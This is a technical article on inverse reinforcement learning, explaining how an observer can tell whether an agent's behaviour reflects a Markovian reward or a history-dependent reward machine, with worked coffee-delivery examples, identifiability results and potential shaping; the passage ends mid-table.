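# Inferring Markovian or history-dependent rewards from an agent's behaviour

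## Markovian rewards, reward machines and inference from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe it in their survey as a way to model another agent's preferences without writing its reward function by hand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward, which is a rule that gives a number for each thing that happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) note in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* that most IRL methods look for a reward that depends only on the agent's present situation. But a reward can also depend on what happened earlier, so an observer who sees only behaviour has to consider both kinds of reward as explanations.

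### Environments, policies and rewards

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, and transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function $r(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.729.

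A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, and an optimal policy maximises the expected return from every state. The useful quantity for what follows is the optimal Q-value $q^*(s,a)$: the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation

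$$q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\Big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}q^*(s',a')\Big),$$

that is, the reward now plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over where the agent might land. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose an agent at a junction can turn left to a coffee machine or right to an office, and from either place it can only return to the junction. It picks up a coffee whenever it reaches the machine without one, and delivers it when it next reaches the office. The only reward is 1 for each delivery. The observer records the agent's location (junction, coffee machine or office) as the state, but not whether the agent is carrying coffee.

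A Markovian reward depends only on the present state, the action and the next state, so it must give the move "junction, right, office" the same number every time. The coffee reward gives that move 1 if the agent has visited the machine since its last delivery and 0 otherwise, so it is history-dependent (many papers say "non-Markovian"). Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what counts as the state. If the observer also recorded whether the agent carries coffee, the same reward would be Markovian.

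### The reward machine

History-dependent rewards could be arbitrarily complicated, since histories grow without limit. A reward machine limits this complexity by summarizing the past in a finite memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite automaton that reads high-level facts about the environment, moves between internal states, and outputs rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, call the internal states nodes, which avoids confusion with the states of the environment.

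In their version a labelling function $L$ attaches one label to each environment state, and the machine consists of

- a finite set $U$ of nodes, with an initial node $u_I$;
- a set of labels that it can read;
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\ell)$, the node it moves to on reading label $\ell$ in node $u$;
- a reward function $\delta_r(u,\ell)$, the number it pays on that move.

The machine for the coffee example needs two nodes, "empty" and "carrying", and starts in "empty". Each location has its own label, and the machine reads the label of the location the agent has just entered.

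| Node | Label read | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | junction | empty | 0 |
| empty | coffee machine | carrying | 0 |
| empty | office | empty | 0 |
| carrying | junction | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | coffee machine | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | office | empty | 1 |

Suppose the agent goes right, comes back, goes left, comes back, and goes right again. Its first arrival at the office gives a reward of 0 because the reward machine is in state "empty". Visiting the coffee machine moves the reward machine to "carrying", where it stays while the agent walks back through the junction. The second arrival at the office gives a reward of 1 and returns the reward machine to "empty". This example simplifies the gridworld that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, where the agent must also avoid breaking decorations and the episode ends when the coffee is delivered.

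Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine, whose memory is finite, can tell histories apart only where a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can describe the difference. It can track "coffee since the last delivery", but it cannot express a reward that grows without limit with the number of visits to the office. They also show that a machine with one node, which remembers nothing, can express every Markovian reward, provided that the node may output a function of state, action and next state and not just a number per label.

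### The product MDP

Pairing each environment state with each node gives a larger MDP, the product MDP. A move in it combines an ordinary move of the agent with the machine's response:

$$p'\big((s',u')\,|\,(s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u'=\delta_u(u,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the reward for that move is $\delta_r(u,L(s'))$. This depends on the present pair and the next one and on nothing earlier, so it is Markovian.

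The coffee example has three locations and two nodes, but only four of the six pairs can occur. The agent is never at the coffee machine in node "empty", because the reward machine updates on the label at arrival and has already moved to "carrying". For the same reason, the agent is never at the office in node "carrying". Turning right at the junction, the move that caused the trouble, is now two different moves. Both lead to (office, empty), but the move from (junction, carrying) gives a reward of 1 and the move from (junction, empty) gives 0.

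Since the product is an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation applies to it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent at the junction with coffee has a Q-value of about 2.91 for turning right and 2.36 for turning left. Without coffee, the values are 2.36 for left and 1.91 for right. The optimal agent therefore alternates between turning left and turning right. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached, so adding the machine's state to the environment's state does not change the task.

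A reward machine can make an environment Markovian, not only a reward. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie et al., 2019) describes a building where pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either a red or a blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The agent's current view is not enough to predict whether the next room holds a cookie. Adding the current node of a four-node machine (no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms but not known which, a cookie in the red room, a cookie in the blue room) makes the prediction as good as one from the whole history.

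An observer, however, does not see the full state of the product MDP. Shehab and colleagues point out that the agent has access to the node when it chooses an action, while the observer sees only the environment's states and their labels. Someone watching the coffee agent sees it at the same junction repeatedly, sometimes turning left and sometimes right.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an optimal control policy reveals the cost function behind it, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to recover utilities from observed choices. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem the form that later work adopted, in which an observer must find the missing reward of an MDP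 from behaviour that is optimal for it. The paper treats both the case where the observer knows the whole policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions).

For a known policy they characterised every reward that makes it optimal. Suppose the reward depends on the state alone, so that a vector $R$ lists it, and rename the actions so that the policy takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

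$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0 .$$

The factor $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the vector of state values under the policy. The condition therefore requires that replacing $a_1$ with another action for one step, then returning to the policy, never raises the expected value of the next state.

$R=0$ always satisfies this condition, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns a reward. Ng and Russell made degeneracy, the large set of rewards that fit equally well, the key issue of their paper. They chose among these rewards by rules of thumb, preferring a reward that separates the best action from the second-best by a wide margin and keeping the rewards small. Jordan Alexander describes these rules in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient.

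Assuming strict optimality also causes a practical problem. An optimal agent never takes an action that is strictly worse than another, so a single mistake in the demonstrations rules out every reward under which another action is better. Only rewards under which the mistaken action is also optimal remain, such as the all-zero reward. Because real demonstrations contain mistakes, most methods instead use a model in which better actions are more probable but worse ones are still possible.

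### Two models of how rewards produce behaviour

*Maximum-entropy optimality* changes the agent's objective. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, where a weight $\lambda>0$ sets the size of the bonus and entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, measures the randomness. Cao and colleagues derive the solution. Each state gets a "soft" value

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

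where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward for the action plus the discounted soft value of the next state, and the policy is

$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big).$$

Every action has positive probability. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum and the agent approaches strict optimality. Shehab and colleagues use this objective on the product MDP. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the basis of the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

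*Boltzmann rationality* leaves the objective alone and puts the noise in the choice:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\alpha\, q^*(s,a')\big)} .$$

Here $q^*$ is the Q-value from the Bellman equation with a hard maximum, and a higher rate $\alpha$ means fewer mistakes. Topper and colleagues apply the formula to reward machines by computing $q^*$ on the product MDP. They build on *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards.

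If $\alpha=1/\lambda$, the two formulas differ only in their Q-values. The Boltzmann agent values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, although its later actions are also random. The maximum-entropy agent accounts for its future randomness and values it. An agent might face two doors, one to a room with one exit and one to a room with four, where all five exits lead to the same place and all rewards are equal. A Boltzmann agent takes each door half the time, whatever $\alpha$ is. A maximum-entropy agent prefers the room with four exits by odds of $4^\gamma$ to 1, so with $\gamma=0.9$ it goes there about 78% of the time, whatever $\lambda$ is. An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer extra reward behind the door to that room.

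The choice between maximum entropy and Boltzmann rationality hardly matters in the coffee example. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=0.2$ and $\alpha=5$, the agent without coffee turns left with probability 0.902 under maximum entropy and 0.904 under Boltzmann rationality. With coffee, it turns right with probability 0.942 and 0.941, respectively.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that reward inference is more robust to errors about the agent when it assumes Boltzmann rationality than when it assumes strict optimality, with maximum entropy somewhere in between. It also proves that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

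### Training reward, inferred reward and cause

People use "the agent's reward" to mean three different things, which the coffee agent illustrates. The *training reward* is the code that someone wrote, which gives 1 for each delivery. The *inferred reward* is the reward that best explains the demonstrations under a chosen behaviour model. The *cause* of the behaviour is some mechanism inside the agent, which need not contain a reward.

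A second reward machine with the same two nodes gives a reward of 1 for picking up a coffee when empty-handed and nothing for delivering it. Its optimal agent also alternates left and right, because it must deliver one coffee before it can be rewarded for picking up the next. Strictly optimal behaviour therefore cannot distinguish this machine from the true one, but noisy behaviour might. Under Boltzmann rationality with the numbers above, the delivery agent slips more often when empty-handed (about 10% of the time, against 6% when carrying), and for the pick-up agent the figures are reversed. This inference depends on an accurate noise model, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the behaviour model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

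The agent may also follow the rule "start left, then always go the opposite way from last time". Training on the delivery reward could well produce that rule, since it earns the maximum reward. Following it requires the agent to remember its last turn, but not to represent coffee or payment.

All three explanations predict the same path through this building, but they predict different behaviour if the building changes. Cao and colleagues want to identify the specific reward, and not just one that fits the behaviour, because predictions about a changed environment depend on it. If someone installs a sink beside the coffee machine, an agent that optimises the pick-up reward will stay there, filling its cup and emptying it into the sink. An agent that optimises deliveries will ignore the sink. The agent with the alternating rule will ignore it too, and will keep walking to the office even after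 someone unplugs the coffee machine.

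## Stating the two hypotheses so that behaviour can separate them

The coffee agent's mixture of left and right turns rules out a Markovian reward only if the observer makes certain further assumptions about the agent and the building.

### The prediction of a Markovian reward

Suppose that the reward is Markovian, the agent discounts at a constant rate over an infinite horizon, the observer records the full state, and the agent is maximum-entropy optimal. After any history that ends in state $s$, the agent's prospects depend only on $s$. To do as well as it can from there, it must choose action probabilities $m(a)$ that maximise

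$$\sum_a m(a)\big(Q(s,a)-\lambda\log m(a)\big).$$

The entropy term makes this expression strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximiser, the maximum-entropy policy that Cao and colleagues derive. The history that led to $s$ does not appear in its formula. For every history $h$ that ends in $s$, then,

$$P(a\,|\,s,h)=\pi(a|s).$$

Two histories that end in the same state but lead to different action probabilities form a distinguishing pair, and they contradict this equation. For example, with the numbers used earlier, the coffee agent turns left at the junction with probability 0.902 when it has just come from the office and 0.058 when it has just come from the coffee machine.

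Shehab and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward machines. The agent's action probabilities depend only on the environment state and the machine's node, so if two label sequences lead to different behaviour in the same state, they must lead to different nodes. One such pair is therefore enough to rule out every machine with a single node.

The observer needs sequences for this test, because totals discard the order of the agent's actions. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) restates a known result: for any policy, however it uses the past, some stationary policy has the same discounted frequency of every state-action pair. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that strictly alternates, starting with a left turn, has the same discounted frequencies as one that turns left with probability 0.55 on every visit. In one standard formulation of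 inverse reinforcement learning, presented by Gleave and Toyer, the goal is to find a policy that matches the demonstrator's expected discounted feature counts. Those counts depend only on the frequencies, so a stationary policy can match the alternating agent exactly.

The test can reveal a history-dependent reward but cannot rule one out. For example, a reward machine might give 1 on every second return to the junction. Its reward depends on history, but the agent returns to the junction every two steps whichever way it turns, so it cannot affect the rewards it receives. A maximum-entropy agent with this reward turns left half the time after every history. No distinguishing pair exists, and the observer cannot tell this agent from one with no reward.

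### What a distinguishing pair refutes

A distinguishing pair shows that at least one of these assumptions is false:

- The reward is Markovian relative to the recorded state.
- The recorded state contains everything that the agent responds to. A fact that only the agent can see would also make its behaviour look history-dependent.
- The horizon is infinite and the discount rate constant. Gleave and Toyer note that with a finite horizon the policy may depend on the time step, so an agent with a deadline can act differently in the same state.
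- The agent keeps the same reward and the same $\lambda$ throughout.
- The agent chooses by a rule that fixes one set of action probabilities for each state, as maximum-entropy optimality does.

The first assumption is under investigation, but the pair alone gives no reason to reject it rather than one of the others. The last assumption matters most to the logic of the test, because the test fails without it.

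### Ties under plain optimality

If two actions tie for the highest Q-value, a strictly optimal agent can choose either one, and its choice can depend on the past. A Markovian reward of 1 for every return to the junction makes left and right equally good, so alternating between them is optimal, and so is always turning left.

Under plain optimality, a distinguishing pair never refutes the whole class of Markovian rewards. If the agent sometimes takes $a$ and sometimes $b$ in state $s$, a Markovian reward only has to satisfy $Q^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,b)$, and the all-zero reward always does. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, add that an agent with this reward might act at random or repeat one action forever.

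Some ties come from the environment, so an observer can't dismiss them all as coincidences just because a small random change to the reward usually breaks them. On a grid, "up, then right" and "right, then up" reach the same cell at the same time, so an agent that cares only about reaching a distant cell is indifferent between them at most steps. If its choice of route depended on its history, the observer would learn nothing about its reward from that.

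The entropy bonus removes this freedom by making tied actions equally likely. Under a Markovian reward, a maximum-entropy agent turns left at the junction with some fixed probability $p$, so the chance of ten alternating turns that start with a left is $p^5(1-p)^5$, which is at most 1/1024 for any such reward. The delivery agent, starting without coffee, produces the same ten turns with probability 0.44.

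*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same uniqueness result for any strongly convex penalty on the policy, such as negative entropy. Boltzmann rationality also supports the test, because its action probabilities depend on the current state's Q-values and not on the past. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names two kinds of agent outside the regularised setting, the deterministic greedy agent and the epsilon-greedy agent, which takes the best action except for a small fraction of random moves. Their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

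### A Markovian reward for every memoryless agent

A distinguishing pair counts against a Markovian reward, but a good Markovian fit is not evidence for one, because a Markovian reward can fit any memoryless agent's behaviour perfectly.

Take any stationary policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and define

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s).$$

Suppose an agent with this reward uses some other probabilities $\pi'$. In state $s$, its expected reward plus entropy bonus is

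$$\lambda\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\big(\log\pi(a|s)-\log\pi'(a|s)\big).$$

This sum is $-\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi'$ and $\pi$, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The agent therefore receives zero at each step if it follows $\pi$ and a negative amount wherever it departs from $\pi$, so $\pi$ is optimal.

An agent that turns left at the junction 70% of the time because it flips a loaded coin has such a reward. With $\lambda=0.2$, the reward is $-0.071$ for turning left and $-0.241$ for turning right. These numbers are the coin's bias expressed in units of reward. They fit the behaviour perfectly, and would fit it equally well if the agent were following a habit or preferred coffee.

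This is one case of a theorem by Cao and colleagues. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

also makes $\pi$ optimal, with $v$ as its soft value, and no other rewards do. Setting $v=0$ gives the log-policy reward. Cao and colleagues explain the size of the family by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, while the policy fixes only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one value of $v$ for each state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same family. The extra terms are known as potential shaping, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the only other freedom concerns things that never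 happen under the optimal policy.

The same construction works for policies that depend on history. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe "unrolling" a process, which means treating the whole history so far as the state. Any history-dependent policy is then a stationary policy of the unrolled process, and the reward $r(h,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|h)$ makes it optimal by the same calculation. For example, a history-dependent reward exactly fits an agent that turns left with probability 0.9 if the next decimal digit of the number $\pi$ is even and 0.1 if it is odd.

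### Restricting both classes in advance

An unrestricted history-dependent model has too many parameters to estimate, and it can fit any behaviour, so a good fit is not evidence about the agent. After 20 turns at the junction there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible histories, and almost every history the observer sees will have occurred only once. A model with a free parameter for each history can then give each observed action a probability close to 1, whatever the agent did.

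Comparing fits is informative only if the observer has limited both classes of reward. Shehab and colleagues assume an upper bound on the number of nodes, let the reward depend only on the node and the label, and look for the smallest machine that produces the observed policy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead use task specifications as candidate rewards. Each specification divides complete trajectories into successes and failures, and the observer chooses the set of specifications and their prior probabilities in advance. This restriction also makes the computation manageable. Their encoding grows linearly with episode length, while naive unrolling makes the number of states grow exponentially.

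The observer has to set these limits before seeing the behaviour. An observer who adds a node or a label each time the model fails will eventually reach a model that fits. The history-dependent class can also always fit at least as well as the Markovian class, because it contains the Markovian class as its one-node case.

The two restrictions also have to match. Suppose the building has an east wing and a west wing, each with its own junction, coffee machine and office, labelled the same way. After each visit to a machine or an office, the agent comes out at the junction of the other wing. The agent is memoryless and heads for the machine 70% of the time in the east wing and 30% in the west. A Markovian reward on labels cannot produce this behaviour, because the same choices lead to the same rewards from either junction. A two-node reward machine can produce it, because it can keep track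 of the wing by switching nodes whenever it reads "junction".

An observer who compared only these two models would conclude that the reward depends on history, although a Markovian reward on locations fits the agent exactly. The distinguishing-pair test avoids this mistake because it compares behaviour only within a single state, and the two junctions are different states. To avoid it too, a comparison of fits needs a Markovian model that can use every fact the reward machine could reconstruct from the labels, including the wing.

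### Dependence on the state description

If the observer adds "carrying coffee" to the recorded state, the distinguishing pair at the junction disappears, because the history through the office now ends in (junction, empty) and the history through the coffee machine ends in (junction, carrying). The agent's behaviour has not changed, but a Markovian reward now explains it. Any conclusion should therefore specify the state description, as in "no Markovian reward on locations explains this agent".

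When the reward is known, enlarging the state is routine. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives an algorithm that takes a decision process whose non-Markovian rewards are written in a suitable language and constructs an equivalent MDP with Markovian rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain why this does not carry over to inference. A designer who wants to reward touching a red tile and then a blue one can add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has touched the red tile, but an observer does not know the reward and so cannot know in advance which parts of the history to add.

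Adding every fact to the state does not help either. Each added fact splits states, leaving fewer pairs of histories that end in the same state. If the state includes the entire history, no two histories share a state, and the test cannot refute anything.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

So far we have asked which rewards fit a given policy. A related question for a designer is whether any Markovian reward would make an agent do a given task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study three kinds of task. They fix the environment, including its states and discount factor, and consider deterministic stationary policies, judging each by its value $V$ from the start state.

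| Task | What the designer specifies | What the reward must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good | Every good policy has a higher value than every bad one |
| Policy ordering | Which policies are better than, worse than or equal to which others, for some pairs | The values have the same order |
| Trajectory ordering | The same for trajectories of $N$ steps | The discounted returns have the same order |

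In the stricter version of the first task, the good policies must also all be optimal, and so have equal values.

Abel and colleagues find tasks of each kind that no Markovian reward can express. Their main example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The policy $\pi_{ij}$ takes $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $a_j$ in $s_1$. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so only $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are acceptable.

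The impossibility is easiest to check when either action moves the agent to the other state. Starting from $s_0$, the value of policy $\pi_{ij}$ is then

$$V_{ij}=\frac{r(s_0,a_i)+\gamma\, r(s_1,a_j)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

The task requires $V_{12}>V_{11}$ and $V_{21}>V_{22}$. Adding these gives $V_{12}+V_{21}>V_{11}+V_{22}$. But each side contains the same four rewards with the same weights, so the sides are equal and the requirements contradict each other. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transitions or the discount factor does not help. A Markovian reward cannot make the better action in one state depend on which action the agent chose in the other.

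Other tasks fail for the same reason, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose state is the agent's position. Another task fails instead because the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what they do in a state that the agent never reaches, so they always have the same value.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, describes the limit geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted state-action frequencies, and a reward and a threshold together define a plane that divides the space. A single Markovian reward can put every good policy above a threshold and every bad one below it exactly when the convex hull of the good points (the smallest convex set that contains them) does not meet the convex hull of the bad ones. In the two-state example the hulls do meet, because the midpoint between $\pi_{12}$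 and $\pi_{21}$ is also the midpoint between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. Miura shows that several Markovian rewards, each with a minimum return that the agent must reach, can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no good policy has the same frequencies as a bad one. Two rewards are enough in this example. The first gives 1 for each $a_2$ and the second gives $-1$, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the minimums are 2 and $-8$. The good policies get about 4.7 and 5.3 on the first reward, so they meet both minimums. $\pi_{11}$ gets 0 on the first reward and misses its minimum, while $\pi_{22}$ gets $-10$ on the second and misses that one.

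Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a Markovian reward exists for a task and returns one if it does. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the discounted state-action frequencies of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
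3. Use linear programming to find rewards that give the acceptable policies equal values and put them above every fringe policy by a margin $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ as large as possible.
4. If $\epsilon>0$, return the rewards. Otherwise, no Markovian reward expresses the task.

The fringe is enough because an agent can always improve a suboptimal policy one state at a time until it is optimal. Any such sequence of improvements from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one must enter the acceptable set through the fringe, so every unacceptable policy is at most as good as some fringe policy. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and similar linear programs handle the two kinds of ordering.

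To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any Markovian reward, and the share that could be fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

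### The reply from preferences over histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences over histories rather than over policies. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for rational choice under risk, some utility function $u$ represents them. A history-dependent reward then always exists, namely $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$ when transition $t$ follows history $h$. In general, computing this reward requires a complete memory of the past.

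For a Markovian reward they need a fifth axiom, "temporal $\gamma$-indifference". In terms of utilities, it requires a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each transition $t$ such that, for any two continuations $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\big(u(A)-u(B)\big).$$

An event before a choice may shrink the difference between the options but must not reverse their order. According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary by transition, represents them.

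The two-state task violates the fifth axiom. In $s_1$, the designer prefers $a_2$ if the agent took $a_1$ in $s_0$, and prefers $a_1$ if it took $a_2$, so the preference depends on the earlier action. Bowling and colleagues reject the example with the unreachable state because its two policies produce identical histories, and they assume that anyone who cares about outcomes must be indifferent between such policies.

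The reply explains where the impossibility results come from without overturning them. How much it narrows them depends on whether a preference that reverses depending on the past is a reasonable goal. "Use each action once" seems to be a reasonable goal, and Bowling and colleagues point to later work that resolves the example by constructing a suitable state. In the two-state case, adding the previous action to the state is enough, just as adding "carrying coffee" was enough for the coffee agent.

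### What one policy reveals about such a task

The inexpressible tasks in the two-state example are sets or orderings of policies, but an observer usually sees an agent follow only one policy. Suppose an agent's task is to use each action once, and it settles on $\pi_{12}$. A Markovian reward of 1 for $a_1$ in $s_0$ and for $a_2$ in $s_1$, and 0 otherwise, makes that policy uniquely optimal. The observer cannot tell from the behaviour that $\pi_{21}$ would have been equally acceptable.

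Evidence appears if the agent picks $\pi_{12}$ or $\pi_{21}$ at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. It then takes $a_2$ in $s_1$ after taking $a_1$ in $s_0$, and $a_1$ in $s_1$ after taking $a_2$ in $s_0$, which is a distinguishing pair. But two agents with different Markovian rewards would produce the same record if they took turns.

Orderings are even harder to observe, since an agent that follows its favourite policy does not show how it ranks the others. Its mistakes give a little evidence, because a maximum-entropy agent is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward, but the log-policy reward fits any such pattern of mistakes. Asking for comparisons between behaviours would give direct evidence, and Gleave and Toyer mention such queries as a way to avoid the ambiguity of demonstrations, though with more work for the person who answers.

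Sometimes one policy is enough to separate the hypotheses. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses an action that gives another reward of 0 or 1. It wants a high average total but dislikes variance. If it dislikes variance enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. Unless the state records the first reward, every optimal policy depends on history, and the agent's choices in a few dozen episodes would supply a distinguishing pair.

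## Fitting a Markovian reward and knowing what it leaves open

It makes sense to fit a Markovian model first, because a history-dependent model is only of interest if it explains something the Markovian one misses. Suppose the delivery agent has $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.2$, and the observer has recorded 1,000 of its turns at the junction. Of these, 489 go left, which matches the agent's long-run share of left turns.

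### The fit, step by step

The observer first decides what the state records and which rewards to consider. The reward can be a table with one free number for each state and action, or a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top f(s,a)$, where a feature might be the distance to a landmark. In the coffee building, the state is the location. The agent has a choice only at the junction, so one feature is enough. It equals 1 for a left turn and 0 for any other move, and its weight $\theta$ is the reward for turning left.

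The observer then chooses a behaviour model, here maximum-entropy optimality, and fixes $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. Doubling every reward and $\lambda$ together leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer cannot infer the scale of the reward from behaviour alone. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of inverse reinforcement learning for travel behaviour, lists this among the limits of the method.

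The likelihood of the demonstrations $D$ under a reward $r$ is

$$P(D|r)=\prod_t \pi_r(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy that the behaviour model gives for $r$. The transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so the observer can drop them and compare rewards by their action probabilities alone.

A popular shortcut skips the policy and assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}$ times the product of its transition probabilities, where $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is correct for maximum-entropy agents in deterministic environments but not in general. In their counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a higher reward than the rest. No action makes that state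 more likely, so the agent acts at random, yet the shortcut assigns higher probability to trajectories through the high-reward state.

The observer can maximise the likelihood by gradient ascent. For a reward that is linear in features, with $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, the gradient is the demonstrations' feature counts minus the counts that the current model predicts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* credits this result to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). The fit stops when the two counts match. In the coffee building, the fitted model therefore predicts a left turn 48.9% of the time, which requires $\theta=0.2\ln(0.489/0.511)\approx-0.009$.

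Instead of maximising, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian approach uses the posterior $P(r|D)\propto P(D|r)P(r)$, where $P(r)$ is the prior. A common way to sample from it is to propose a small change to the current reward, compute the resulting policy, and accept the change with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. After many steps, the distribution of the rewards visited approximates the posterior.

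The last step is to check the fitted policy against the data. Cao and colleagues estimate the agent's policy as the fraction of visits to $s$ on which it took $a$. This estimate converges to the true probability if the agent has a stationary policy and keeps returning to $s$. If the model has a separate reward for each state and action, the fitted policy can always match these fractions when they are positive, because the log-policy reward reproduces them. The fit can fail within a state only when features restrict the reward.

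### Potential shaping

Even a perfect fit leaves many rewards standing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move. Along a trajectory these terms cancel in pairs. After $T$ steps the return has changed by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The first part vanishes as $T$ grows, provided that $\gamma<1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded, and the second part is fixed before the agent acts. Every Q-value in state $s$ therefore falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the differences between actions stay as they were.

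In this example there are two states, A and B, and the agent can either stay or move to the other state. The original reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=0.9$. The other two columns show the rewards that result from applying two different potentials to it.

| Move | Original reward | $\Phi(A)=0,\ \Phi(B)=2$ | $\Phi(A)=9,\ \Phi(B)=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
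| A to B | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | −1.9 |

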